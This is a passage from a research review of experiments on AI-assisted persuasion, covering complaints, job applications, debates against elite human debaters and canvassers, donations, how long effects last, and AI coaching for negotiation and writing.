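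Van Inwegen and colleagues also checked whether the program had misled employers. If good writing is a sign of a good worker, correcting people's CVs could trick employers into hiring worse ones. Employers' private ratings of workers at the end of each job averaged about 8.84 out of 10, whether or not the worker had been offered the program. The study was probably large enough to detect a moderate drop in the quality of the extra hires, but not a very small one. The researchers therefore think clearer CVs helped employers see what applicants could do, which would make this honest persuasion.

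### Complaints to financial companies

*The adoption and efficacy of large language models in US consumer financial complaints* (Shin, Kim and Shin, 2026) examined chatbot use outside the laboratory, analysing 1,134,512 complaints that Americans made between 2015 and 2024 through the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a government agency. The agency forwards each complaint to the company concerned, which can offer money, offer another remedy such as a change to a loan, or just explain its decision. The study counted money and other remedies as relief.

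Consumers don't have to say whether they used AI, so the researchers used a commercial AI detector, which estimates the probability that AI wrote a text. They treated complaints scoring at least 99% as AI-written and those scoring 5% or less as human-written. The detector flagged almost no complaints as AI-written before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, but flagged 9.8% by March 2024.

After ChatGPT's release, 49.3% of AI-written complaints won relief, compared with 39.9% of human-written ones. The people who chose to use AI may have had stronger cases or been more persistent, so AI may not have caused the gap.

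#### How the instrumental variable works

To deal with this problem, Shin and colleagues looked for instrumental variables, which here means factors that make people more likely to use AI but don't affect a company's decision in any other way. They used two, both measured in a consumer's postal area before ChatGPT came out: the share of households with internet access, and the share of residents who speak a language other than English at home. People need the internet to use a chatbot, and those who are less comfortable writing in English have more reason to use one.

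They first built a model that predicts the probability that AI wrote each complaint. It uses the two instruments, the date, the state, the financial product, the type of problem, and the area's income, education, employment and number of households. AI-written complaints were more common in areas with more internet access and in areas where more people spoke another language.

They then calculated how far each person's actual use of AI differed from the prediction, using the formula

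*r* = (*u* − *p*) / √(*p*(1 − *p*)),

where *u* is 1 if AI wrote the complaint and 0 if it did not, and *p* is the predicted probability. Suppose the model gives a consumer a 10% chance of using AI. If she uses it, *r* is 0.9 / 0.3 = 3, and if she doesn't, *r* is −0.1 / 0.3, or about −0.33. A high value means that she used AI although little about her area or her complaint suggested that she would. Something the researchers can't observe, such as unusual persistence or trouble with writing, may be the reason.

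Finally, they built a second model to predict whether a complaint won relief. Its inputs are *r*, whether AI wrote the complaint, the same background information and a numerical summary of what the complaint is about. If the method works, *r* accounts for the hidden differences between people who use AI and people who don't, so the model isolates the effect of AI itself. The estimated effect was a 6.9 percentage point increase in the chance of winning relief (95% confidence interval 4.9 to 8.9).

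The model also suggests that without AI, AI users would have done worse than other people. Correcting for this hidden disadvantage raises the estimate, but it remains below the raw gap of 9.4 points because AI users also tended to complain at times, from places and about problems for which relief was more common. Controlling for these factors lowers the estimate by more than the correction raises it.

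#### What would break the inference

The estimate would be wrong if internet access or language affected companies' decisions other than through AI. For example, staff can see a consumer's address and might treat people from some areas differently. As a check, Shin and colleagues looked at 624,588 complaints from before ChatGPT, when internet access and language should have made no difference to relief, and found no significant association. But in an earlier version of the study, *The Adoption and Efficacy of Large Language Models*, Shin, Kim and Shin (2025) found a weak association when they tested internet access alone. The check also can't rule out that other changes in these areas after 2022 affected relief.

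AI may also have led some people to complain who otherwise wouldn't have. If their cases were unusually strong or weak, the comparison would partly reflect the strength of those cases.

Errors in AI detection are another possible problem. In the 2025 version, Shin and colleagues tested the detector on 100 old complaints and on copies that ChatGPT had edited. The originals had an average AI score of 5% and the edited copies 93%. But a quarter of the edited copies scored below 96%, so the 99% threshold would have missed them. Missing some AI use at random would usually make the effect look smaller than it is. Mistaking polished human writing for AI would be worse, because the success of people who write well or have a lawyer would then look like an effect of AI. The detector flagged very few complaints from before ChatGPT, which suggests that it rarely made this mistake.

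The effect was positive in every version, but its size is less certain. The estimate was 10.3 points in the 2025 version, and almost 30 in an alternative calculation with a simpler model. In the 2025 version's main analysis, AI use multiplied the odds of relief by about 1.6, but this fell to about 1.2 after accounting for which company was involved. The confidence interval around the 6.9-point estimate doesn't include the uncertainty about which model is right.

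#### The same facts, better presented

The published study also includes three experiments that don't depend on the instruments or the detector. In the first, Shin and colleagues had ChatGPT edit 20 real complaints to make them clearer, more coherent or more professional without changing the facts. They then asked 301 people to imagine handling complaints and to rate, from 1 to 7, how likely they would be to offer money. Edited complaints scored 0.31 points higher than the originals. In the second experiment, with 303 people who had worked in finance, the gain was 0.32. The third used different complaints and kept the edited versions about as long as the originals, and the gain was 0.17.

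These gains are fairly large for changes in presentation. In a pilot study, real complaints that had won money scored 0.55 points higher than those that hadn't, and the gain in the first experiment was more than half that difference. However, the researchers did the editing and kept the facts the same. A consumer working alone might accept a draft that adds a false detail, or might fail to give the chatbot an important fact.

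The complaint records don't show which consumers deserved relief. The 6.9 points could therefore come both from people who got what a company owed them and from people who persuaded a company to pay for their own mistakes. The study can't show whether AI helped one group more than the other.

### Choosing among drafts

Some people ask AI for several drafts and send the best one. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) tested a simple version of this in late 2022 with GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, GPT-4's predecessors. People read five AI messages in favour of a policy and picked the one they thought would be most persuasive. Other people wrote their own messages, and in the study on smoking they could win $100 for the best one. The table shows how many percentage points the messages moved readers' support, compared with a text on an unrelated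 topic.

| Message | Ban on smoking in public places | Ban on assault weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a person | 3.36 | 2.35 |
| Written by AI | 3.62 | 1.81 |
| Written by AI and chosen by a person | 5.04 | 2.35 |

Across both policies, the chosen AI messages did 0.56 points better than the human-written ones (interval −0.94 to 2.06). This result is consistent with both no uplift and the 1.41 points that Röttger and colleagues found. The chosen messages did 0.94 points better than unselected AI messages (−0.01 to 1.88), so people may have had some ability to pick the better drafts.

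Choosing a message is probably quicker than writing one, even if it made people no more persuasive. The people writing about smoking had to produce at least 125 words, while those who chose a message only had to read.

### Charity adverts

In *Mind the Gap!* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2025), people in writing-related jobs wrote adverts for the World Wildlife Fund, an environmental charity, in English or Spanish. Some had an AI assistant that could draft text, continue a sentence or reframe a passage, for example by adding statistics about what would happen without donations. All the writers could earn a bonus for persuasive adverts. Then 720 people in the United States each read an advert or the charity's mission statement and divided £1.50 between themselves and the charity.

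Readers gave 72p on average, and donations didn't differ significantly between adverts by people with AI, adverts by people without it, adverts by AI alone and the mission statement. The one notable difference was that 31% of those who read English adverts by unaided writers gave nothing, compared with 16% of those who read the mission statement. This isn't evidence that AI helped, because nobody had used AI to write the mission statement for the study. With so many groups to compare, one difference of this size could also be due to chance.

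The study could easily have missed a modest benefit, because each group had only about 80 donors and at most 16 adverts. If donations had a standard deviation of 50p, the margin of error for a difference between two groups would be about 15p either way, or a fifth of the average donation. Weaker English might also have hidden a benefit from the assistant, since everyone who wrote in English without AI was a native speaker, while half of those who wrote in English with AI were native Spanish speakers. The assistant used a small version of Llama 3.1, a model from 2024, which may have been less helpful than the larger chatbots that Röttger and colleagues used.

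Donors' beliefs about who wrote the adverts may have mattered more than who actually wrote them. Biswas and colleagues asked donors whether a human or an AI had written the advert, and the donors couldn't tell. They suspected AI in 57% of cases when it had played no part and in 54% when it had. But donors who suspected AI were more likely to give nothing. The pattern was strongest among Spanish-speaking women, who gave 73p on average if they thought AI had written the advert and 94p if they thought a person had.

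People who didn't want to give may have been quicker to suspect AI, so this doesn't prove that suspicion reduces donations. If suspicion does reduce donations, AI help could backfire when the target suspects it, and a volunteer who wrote her own appeal could also lose donations if a neighbour wrongly suspects AI.

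## How well do language models persuade when they argue by themselves?

Experiments that compare AI with human persuaders can estimate how much more persuasive people would be if they let AI argue for them. Until early 2025, such experiments found that AI was, on average, about as persuasive as ordinary people. In experiments that ended in May 2026, AI changed opinions more than champion debaters and professional fundraisers did.

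### The record up to 2025

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) ran online debates between December 2023 and April 2024 for *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. Each of 900 Americans debated either GPT-4 or another participant on a question such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. A computer assigned the sides at random. Participants had ten minutes to make their case, answer their opponent and conclude, and they rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate. Some opponents, both human and AI, received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

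GPT-4 with this personal data was more persuasive than human opponents without it. Participants who debated it had 81% higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent (95% confidence interval 26% to 161%). Salvi and colleagues also express this as 64.4%, which is 1.812 / (1 + 1.812). This means that if we compared someone who debated GPT-4 with someone who debated a human, and they didn't end up agreeing with their opponents equally, there would be a 64.4% chance that the person who debated GPT-4 agreed more. It is not the share of debates GPT-4 won or the share of people it persuaded.

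Without the personal data, GPT-4 had no significant lead over people. Its estimated advantage in odds was 22%, but the interval ran from −16% to 77%, so the experiment could have missed a substantial lead. The benefit of personal data is also uncertain. In *Author Correction*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) fixed a calculation error and withdrew their earlier finding that GPT-4 did significantly better with the data than without it. If the data made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least as large as the one observed about 7% of the time.

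The debate format probably made both humans and GPT-4 less persuasive. Participants had to argue for their assigned side, and they tended to become more convinced of it in every condition except the one where GPT-4 had their personal data. The instructions also limited GPT-4 to one or two sentences at each stage of the debate.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 comparisons from seven studies, including these debates, with 17,422 participants. On average, AI was more persuasive than people by 0.02 standard deviations (interval −0.05 to 0.09), or 0.4 points on a scale from 0 to 100 if the standard deviation is 20 points.

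This average was already out of date when the paper appeared in December 2025. The search for studies had ended in May, the newest model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and seven of the 12 comparisons used single messages rather than conversations. The results also varied more than chance would explain. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) attributes most of this variation to the choice of model, the topic and whether the AI held a conversation. That may be right, but the calculation behind it estimates six numbers from 12 results, and Hölbling and colleagues themselves warn that it may fit noise. It also implies that GPT-3 was more persuasive than GPT-4 with the other factors equal, which is hard to believe.

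In many early experiments, the human persuaders also had little reason to try hard. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid human persuaders for succeeding. Targets took a ten-question quiz while chatting with a partner who argued for an assigned answer, which could be right or wrong. They chose the assigned answer 67.5% of the time when the partner was Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 59.9% when it was a person. But Claude became less persuasive over repeated interactions, while the human persuaders did not. A similar decline could affect a tenant whose AI agent exchanges dozens of emails with the same landlord.

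### Winning a debate and changing a mind

The human persuaders in these experiments were mostly ordinary members of online survey panels. Debating competitions offer stronger opponents, but their judges decide who argued better. Judges can vote for a side they still disagree with, so an AI could win every vote without changing any judge's opinion.

Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *This House Debates AI*, tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model from 2024, against 20 experienced human debaters. It took part in 100 Oxford-style debates, in which two sides take turns arguing for and against a motion. Five people rated each debate without knowing who the debaters were. The AI had a win rate of 51.2% and ranked sixth of the 21 debaters by average score. The margin of error on that win rate is more than four percentage points either way, even if all 500 verdicts were independent, so the AI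 may have been slightly better or slightly worse than its opponents. Raters generally scored it higher than the humans for clarity and confidence, but not for convincingness, evidence or originality.

The raters' own opinions tended to shift towards the side they thought had won, whether that side was human or AI, but it isn't clear why. A strong performance may have changed the raters' minds, or raters who came to agree with one side may have been more likely to call it the winner.

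DeepDebater uses several AI agents to prepare and deliver debate speeches. *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* (Roush, 2025) reports that expert debate coaches preferred its arguments, evidence and cases. The coaches were judging the quality of the debating, so despite the paper's title, their preference doesn't show that the speeches would change anyone's opinion.

### AI against prepared and well-paid persuaders

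Hackenburg and colleagues brought in skilled human persuaders and measured how much targets' opinions changed. Their four experiments, run between October 2025 and May 2026, included 18,978 conversations and 6,923 targets. In the three experiments on political opinions, targets discussed one of ten British policy proposals, typically for 14 minutes. The researchers didn't tell them whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The AI models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

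The random laypeople came from an online survey panel. To find better persuaders, the researchers held a three-week, four-round tournament among 1,154 people from the same panel. They invited roughly the best tenth to face the AI as "selected laypeople". The elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four of them were world champions. The debaters also voted on which proposals the experiments would use. The canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm, and half of them had held about 10,000 or more conversations in their careers.

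The table shows how far each group moved targets, in percentage points compared with a control group, and how much further AI moved them.

| Persuaders | Number | Pay per hour | Bonuses | Preparation | Effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | £12 | £10 for the top tenth | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | £24 | £250 to £1,000 for the top four; about £8 per conversation | Four days' notice; three hours of tournament conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
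| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 | £250 to £1,000 for the top four; about £8.50 per conversation | Three weeks' notice; eight hours of paid research; about five practice conversations | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 | £250 to £1,000 for the top four | A week's notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |

AI's effect was about 13 points, and each lead had a margin of error of about 1.5 points. AI did better on all ten proposals. Among targets who had opposed the position their partner argued for, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to people, depending on the group.

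These averages could hide a few people who were as persuasive as the AI, so Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of each layperson and debater. The highest estimate was 9.9 points, 4 points below the AI's average in the same experiments. But most people held only about 8 to 25 conversations, too few to measure one person's ability well, so the researchers moved each estimate towards the average for that person's group. This is a standard way to reduce random error, but it can also make an exceptional persuader look ordinary. Without this adjustment, three of the 318 estimates were significantly higher than the AI's. Chance would have produced about 16 if everyone had been exactly as persuasive as the AI, so these three are little evidence of exceptional persuaders.

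The debaters' results also suggest that skill at winning debates helps only a little in changing minds. The debaters had more time to prepare than the selected laypeople and had chosen the proposals, but they moved targets only 1.1 points more, a gap that could be due to chance.

AI's lead probably came from the amount of information it could send. Its messages averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the elite debaters, and a version restricted to human speed and length did no better than coached debaters. AI still led by 6.0 points when human persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the target's values or listening than on facts.

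### What a person gains by delegating

If someone has AI argue for them in a conversation they would otherwise have had themselves, AI's lead over people like them is a reasonable estimate of what they gain. On these figures, an ordinary person would gain about 8 points and an elite debater less than 5. Delegation therefore helps weaker persuaders most and removes most of the advantage that skilled persuaders have over them. Someone who would never have contacted the target gains AI's full effect of 13 points.

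These estimates assume that the person sets up the AI as well as Hackenburg and colleagues did. They told the models to persuade by providing information, the strategy that had worked best in earlier research. An ordinary user might give worse instructions or choose a less persuasive model. But users could also do better than the researchers by telling the AI things about the target that a stranger wouldn't know. The experiments didn't test this.

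### Real donations

People can change a survey answer without giving anything up, so the fourth experiment tested whether targets would give away money. Targets talked with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a fundraising firm that had raised money for Save the Children from 2016 to 2023. The targets then chose how much of a £1 bonus to donate to the charity. The AI was instructed to give concrete facts about what individual donations achieve.

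Compared with a conversation about an unrelated topic, talking to the canvassers raised donations by 6.6p and talking to the AI raised them by 21.3p. The difference was 14.7p, or 14.7 percentage points of the bonus (interval 11.3 to 18.1). Compared with the canvassers, the AI persuaded a larger share of people to give anything, by 6 percentage points, and those who gave also gave more.

Hackenburg and colleagues describe the AI as more than three times as effective as the canvassers. That ratio is less certain than the finding that the AI did better, because the canvassers' effect could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.5p to 11.6p. The task also differed greatly from the canvassers' usual work. AppcoUK's earlier campaigns for the charity had raised £824,297 from 22,583 donors, or about £36 each, while the targets in the experiment were dividing £1 they had just received. The AI might not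 have the same advantage when a donor has to give £36 of their own money.

### Months later

In September 2026, the researchers asked the targets for their opinions again. In the political experiments, 2,782 people replied, typically ten months after their conversations. The table shows the effects in this group, in percentage points.

| Persuader | Straight after the conversation | Five to ten months later | 95% interval for the later effect |
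|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 | 0.4 to 3.3 |
| People | 7.3 | 0.4 | −1.1 to 1.9 |

Months later, AI's lead over people had shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5 (0.5 to 2.4). Some of the immediate effect might have come from targets giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted, but that is a poor explanation for a difference that lasts for months. About 14% of AI's original effect remained, compared with 5% of people's. This doesn't establish that AI's effects fade more slowly, because the interval for people extends to a quarter.

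In the donation experiment, talking to the AI rather than a canvasser had no detectable lasting effect on giving. When targets received another £1 about four and a half months later, the difference in donations between the two groups was 1.4p, with an interval from −2.2p to 5.0p.

How much this fading matters depends on what the persuader wants. A campaigner who uses AI to talk to voters in January would have little effect left by a November election, unless further conversations renewed it, which the researchers didn't test. Fading matters less to a fundraiser who has already collected the money, or to a tenant who needs her landlord to agree only once to a new boiler.

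### Campaign adverts

A political campaign's alternative to an AI conversation is often an advert. In their 2025 study with a five-week follow-up, Chen, Kalla and colleagues did not find AI conversations significantly more persuasive than campaign adverts. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, repeated the comparison in August 2025 with newer models and 12,988 Americans. Some participants talked with one of four chatbots, others watched a 30-to-60-second video of a human advocate, and a control group saw no political content.

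One question was whether illegal immigrants should be eligible for the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge local residents. The chatbots raised the share of people in favour by 20.3 percentage points, and the video raised it by 13.5. These are changes in a share, so they aren't comparable with the average shifts that Hackenburg and colleagues measured.

The comparison on the minimum wage is weaker. Because of a technical fault, participants who should have seen an advert against raising it saw a blank page. Chen, Kalla and Le therefore used the advert's effect from the 2025 study, adjusted for differences between the two studies' participants. The adjustment lowered the advert's effect from 9.7 points to 5.9, compared with 13.6 for the chatbots, so the size of the chatbots' lead depends heavily on how well the adjustment worked.

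Other comparisons with adverts are even less direct. Tadepalli cites a study of voters before recent American, Canadian and Polish elections, in which conversations with AI had several times the effect of a typical political advert. Chen, Kalla and Le object that the figures for adverts came from earlier experiments, with different participants and settings.

None of these comparisons separates the effect of AI from the effect of conversation. In the August experiment, the chatbot typically wrote 614 words over seven turns, which takes several minutes to read and answer. A human volunteer who had that much time with a voter might also be more persuasive than a one-minute video. An advert may still be the better choice for a campaign that can't get voters to stay and talk.

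Chen, Kalla and Le also found that the choice of model and instructions mattered. In a second experiment, in November 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 shifted the share of people on its side by 18.7 points on average, and Grok 4 by 11.8. Giving every model the same instruction to rely on information did not consistently help. GPT-5's effect was 20.4 points when it was simply told to persuade, but 11.0 when it was told to use information. Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect was somewhat larger with the information instructions, at 20.3 points compared with 17.4. A campaigner who used GPT-5 and followed the advice from earlier research could have lost almost half the effect.

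### Speech, strangers and other persuaders

In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, the human persuaders compared with the AI had to type, although debaters and canvassers usually speak. They also couldn't start typing until the target had replied. The researchers disabled pasting so that nobody could use AI text, but this also kept persuaders from pasting in prepared answers, whereas a fundraiser working by text message could write good answers in advance and reuse them.

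People may be more persuasive when the target can hear or see them than in text. Hackenburg and colleagues cite some evidence against a large benefit. Political messages are only slightly more persuasive as video than as text, and adding careful, non-judgemental listening to video calls did not make them more persuasive. AI can also speak. *Researchers used AI phone calls* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which 4,300 American adults discussed politics by phone with AI callers. The callers were about equally persuasive whether they sounded male or female. But the study compared AI voices only with each other, so it can't show whether AI would still be more persuasive than people over the phone.

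It is also unclear how much the results depend on targets not knowing whether they were talking to AI. In the debates run by Salvi and colleagues, participants recognised GPT-4 about three-quarters of the time, and those who thought their opponent was an AI agreed with it more. They may have found it easier to concede to a machine, or suspected AI because the arguments were good. Earlier research cited by Hackenburg and colleagues found that labelling messages as AI-generated didn't make them less persuasive.

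The targets were paid volunteers who had agreed to a conversation. A large part of a canvasser's job is getting busy strangers to stop and listen, and AI's lead doesn't help a persuader who can't start a conversation.

Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, Linch (2026) distinguishes typical professionals from the very best, such as Zhou Enlai in diplomacy or Bill Clinton in face-to-face political conversation. The canvassers were experienced professionals, but nothing suggests they were the world's best fundraisers. Four of the debaters had been the best in the world, but at persuading judges. Linch also counts building relationships and attracting attention as persuasive abilities, and a 14-minute conversation with an assigned partner tests neither very well.

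Persuaders and targets in these experiments were also strangers. People often try to persuade someone who already knows them, which can help or hurt their case. For example, a landlord may know that his tenant has always paid her rent on time and never complained without good reason. A short message from her might persuade him more than a long one from her AI agent, even if the agent would do better with a landlord who had never met her.

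## Does AI coaching make people better persuaders?

AI coaching has helped novices bargain and write better cover letters, but nobody has clearly shown that it makes people better at changing minds. The strongest test is the second experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, who let elite debaters train with the AI that had just beaten them. Board game players have improved after exposure to AI that surpassed them, so it seemed possible that debaters would too.

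### Debaters who trained with the AI

Of the 56 debaters who had faced the AI, 43 came back for two four-hour sessions with the coaching tool. Each debater held about five practice conversations with the AI and could read the researchers' instructions to it. They could also read transcripts of their own earlier conversations, marked with how far each target's opinion had moved and what the AI would have written instead. Until then, nobody had told them how persuasive they had been. They then argued about the same policy proposals again, on their own.

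After coaching, the debaters wrote messages that were 19% longer and made 54% more fact-checkable claims per conversation, up from about three to four and a half. But they moved targets only 1.0 percentage point further than before (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 2.5).

That result is compatible with either no benefit or a useful one. Before coaching, the debaters had moved targets by 8.3 points, so an extra 2.5 would be an improvement of about 30%. A gain of about one point is also what we would expect from the extra claims. The AI made about 37 claims per conversation and, in the debaters' first experiment, moved targets 6.0 points more than the debaters did. If every doubling of the number of claims adds the same amount, each doubling is worth about 1.7 points, and 54% more claims should add 1.0. By this estimate, the debaters were right to learn to make more claims, but they couldn't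 make nearly as many as the AI. To match it, they would have needed eight times as many claims as they made after coaching.

The experiment had no group of debaters who came back without coaching. The 43 had already held about 20 conversations each on these proposals and might have improved anyway, in which case coaching contributed less than 1.0 points. The second set of targets may also have been harder to persuade, which would hide some of the benefit. Comparing the debaters with the AI gives a rough check, since the AI had no coaching between the experiments. Its lead over the debaters shrank from 6.0 points to 4.1, so they gained 1.9 points relative to the AI, with an interval of about −0.2 to 4.0 if the two leads are treated as independent. This comparison assumes the AI was equally persuasive both times.

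The elite debaters probably also had the least to learn, having competed for 8.9 years on average. Random laypeople, whom Hackenburg and colleagues didn't coach, moved targets by 4.7 points, 3.6 fewer than the debaters did before coaching.

### An AI at human speed

In the same experiment, some targets talked to an AI that had to write about as slowly and as briefly as a debater. A program delayed each reply by about a minute and a half. Message length was harder to control, because the models followed length instructions only loosely, so the researchers reset the target every day using the formula

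*ℓ* = (*E* − *pM*) / (1 − *p*),

where *E* is the average length they wanted, *M* the model's average so far, and *p* the share of the data already collected. If they wanted 50 words and the model had averaged 60 by the halfway point, the next target would be (50 − 30) / 0.5 = 40 words.

| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds per reply | Points behind the full-speed AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters before coaching | 54 | 95 | 6.0 |
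| Debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | 4.1 |
| Slowed AI | 55 | 92 | 4.2 |
| Full-speed AI | 294 | Under 1 | 0 |

The coached debaters and the slowed AI tied, with a difference of 0.0 points (−1.7 to 1.6). Speed and length seem to account for about 4 points of the AI's original 6-point lead. Coaching can't close that part of the gap, because no one can type 294 words in under a second. The other 2 points must come from something else, such as a better choice of arguments, which the debaters may have learned from the tool. This split is rough because it combines results from two experiments.

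Targets' ratings also suggest that the slowed AI was less persuasive mainly because it gave less information. On a 100-point scale, targets rated both the strength of its arguments and how much they had learnt about 12 points lower, but how understood they felt only 7 points lower.

However, the number of claims can't be the whole explanation. The slowed AI still made about 12 claims per conversation, more than twice as many as the coached debaters, partly because its conversations had more turns (6.4 compared with 4.7). By the doubling rule, that should have put the AI about 2 points ahead. Each of the debaters' claims was apparently more persuasive, perhaps because they chose ones that suited the person they were talking to.

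The limit on speed also matters less outside a live text chat. A tenant writing a letter to her landlord can take all evening. If she phones him, she can talk much faster than she types, and an AI caller could not usefully talk much faster than she does. The skills coaching teaches might matter more in both cases, but the debaters' experiment didn't cover either.

### Coaching for a better deal

Novices have more to gain, and one group of them learnt to bargain. Shea, Kallala and colleagues (2024), in *ACE*, tested an AI coach for people buying something from a single seller. They recorded business students haggling over cars and, with advice from experts, drew up a list of eight mistakes. Some of these are a matter of arithmetic. For example, a buyer's counteroffer counts as strong only if

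*O<sub>t</sub>* < (*O<sub>t−1</sub>* + min(*S*, *W*)) / 2,

where *O<sub>t−1</sub>* is the buyer's previous offer, *S* the seller's current price and *W* the most the buyer will pay. Someone who has offered $11,000, can't go above $13,500 and faces a seller asking $14,500 should therefore offer less than $12,250. Other mistakes concern wording, such as naming a price without giving a reason. After a practice negotiation, the coach points out each mistake it has found, explains why it matters and rewrites the buyer's message.

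In the main trial, 374 Americans first bargained with a chatbot over a used car. Some then got feedback from ACE, some got more general advice from GPT-4, and the rest got neither. Everyone then bargained with a chatbot again, without help, over the rent for a summer flat.

| Feedback after the first negotiation | Buyers | Average rent agreed | Average length of the second negotiation |
|---|---|---|---|
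| ACE | 119 | $7,528 | 504 seconds |
| General advice from GPT-4 | 129 | $7,751 | 402 seconds |
| None | 126 | $7,827 | 363 seconds |

ACE saved buyers about $300 compared with no feedback, with an interval of roughly $160 to $440. Everyone bargained alone the second time, so the savings came from the earlier coaching. General advice made no clear difference, so a tenant who just asks a chatbot how her rehearsal went may not bargain any better, though newer models may give better general advice than GPT-4 did.

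The outcome here was a better deal, which doesn't require changing anyone's mind about what the flat is worth. Buyers were also negotiating with a chatbot, which was programmed to start with a tougher limit than its real one and relax it after several exchanges, so a buyer who simply kept going would get a lower price. Buyers coached by ACE did keep going for longer. The chatbot's instructions also ruled out any rent below $7,500, yet rents in the ACE group averaged only $28 more than that and varied by hundreds of dollars, so many buyers must have paid less than the minimum. A human landlord might have ended the conversation, and Shea and colleagues acknowledge that language models tend to be agreeable and don't bargain hard.

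The buyers barely noticed the benefit. When they rated their own improvement on a five-point scale, the ACE group averaged 4.34 and the group without feedback averaged 4.17. The differences among the three groups could easily be due to chance.

### Learning to write persuasively

Two tools for teaching argument are closer to AI writing help, because people had them open while they wrote. *AL* (Wambsganss, Niklaus and colleagues, 2020) presents a program of the same name that highlights the claims and supporting premises in a student's text, draws the links between them and flags unsupported claims. In a trial with 54 students, those using AL wrote 5.1 supported arguments on average, compared with 3.2 for students who used a form with boxes for a claim and its premise. Two raters also scored the AL texts 0.6 points higher for persuasiveness on a five-point scale. Wambsganss and colleagues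 calculate that chance would produce a persuasiveness gap this large about once in a hundred trials, but the averages and spreads they report imply about once in twenty.

In *Persua*, Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2022) asked whether examples would help more than a diagram of the argument. Their program compares a user's text with arguments that did well on ChangeMyView, an online forum where people invite others to change their minds. It shows which kinds of appeal the user's text lacks, such as logic, evidence or emotion. Eighteen students used Persua, and another 18 used a simpler program modelled on AL. Two debating experts scored each student's first and last drafts from 1 to 5.

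When students wrote an argument about abortion from scratch, their scores rose by 0.56 with Persua and 0.11 with the simpler program. When they improved an existing paragraph about having children, their scores rose by 1.78 and 1.08 respectively. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the trial had so few students that it could easily have missed a real benefit.

Both trials measured quality ratings, and neither tested what students had learnt once the tool was taken away. A later study, *Improving Students' Argumentation Skills Using Dynamic Machine-Learning–Based Modeling* (Wambsganss, Janson and colleagues, 2024), came closer to testing coaching. Students used a feedback tool repeatedly over three months and were then tested on a different subject. They improved more than students who had worked with fixed models of a good argument or with none. But the reported improvement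 was in how well the arguments held together formally, which is different from whether anyone found them convincing.

The clearest evidence that people can learn from AI and then write better without it comes from a study of cover letters. In *Coach not crutch* (Lira, 2025), 2,238 people were given a short lesson on clear professional writing. Some then practised rewriting a letter with an AI tool that revised text using the lesson's principles, some practised alone, and others didn't practise. The next day, everyone who returned rewrote a new letter without AI. Those who had practised with AI did better than those who had practised alone by 0.41 standard deviations, so their average letter was better than about two-thirds of the other group's. People who had practised alone did no better than those who hadn't practised.

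These scores are GPT-4o's ratings of the letters' quality, based on the same principles the AI tool had applied. Writers could therefore gain marks by copying the tool's short sentences and clear layout, even if employers wouldn't care about either. The study involved no real employers, but human readers compared pairs of letters written straight after practice and picked the one they thought more likely to win an interview. They showed a smaller preference for the AI group, choosing its letters 54% of the time and letters from people who had practised alone 50% of the time.

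Another experiment compared the AI tool with feedback from 49 professional editors with an average of 25 years' experience. The AI group scored 0.20 standard deviations higher on GPT-4o's ratings, but readers choosing whom to interview picked letters from both groups equally often.

Practice may not have mattered much. In another of Lira's experiments, people who only looked at one letter rewritten by AI later did as well as those who had practised with the tool. The debaters could also see what the AI would have written, and they imitated it. But the AI's debate replies were harder to imitate than a cover letter. Someone who has seen a good one-page letter can write another within a few minutes, whereas a debater who has seen a 294-word reply full of facts still has to find the facts and type them while the target waits.

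### What feedback adds to practice

A chatbot that plays the landlord gives the tenant practice, but she may not learn whether she is doing well. *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?* (Louie, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that separated practice from feedback. In it, 94 novice counsellors talked by text with AI-simulated patients. During a 20-minute practice session, half also received AI feedback on each message, including an explanation and an alternative reply. The researchers used software to identify messages that used a skill well, and compared a 10-minute conversation before the session with one after it.

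The trial shows how practice alone can teach the wrong thing. Among counsellors who practised without feedback, the share of messages showing strong empathy fell by 9.6 percentage points. Among those who had feedback, it rose by 5.4 points. That rise could be due to chance, but the 15-point difference between the groups probably isn't. Feedback may also have improved how counsellors asked questions and reflected back what patients had said, but the groups didn't differ significantly on those skills. Counselling isn't persuasion, though, and these counsellors were supposed to listen rather than push their own solutions.

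Louie and colleagues suggest that the counsellors were adapting to the simulated patients. The patients reacted sceptically to advice, so both groups gave bad advice less often. But the patients responded much the same whether or not a counsellor showed empathy, so counsellors without feedback had no reason to keep showing it. Some of these counsellors reported repeatedly rewording the same solution to persuade the patient. A tenant who rehearses with a chatbot may likewise learn what works on the chatbot rather than on her landlord.

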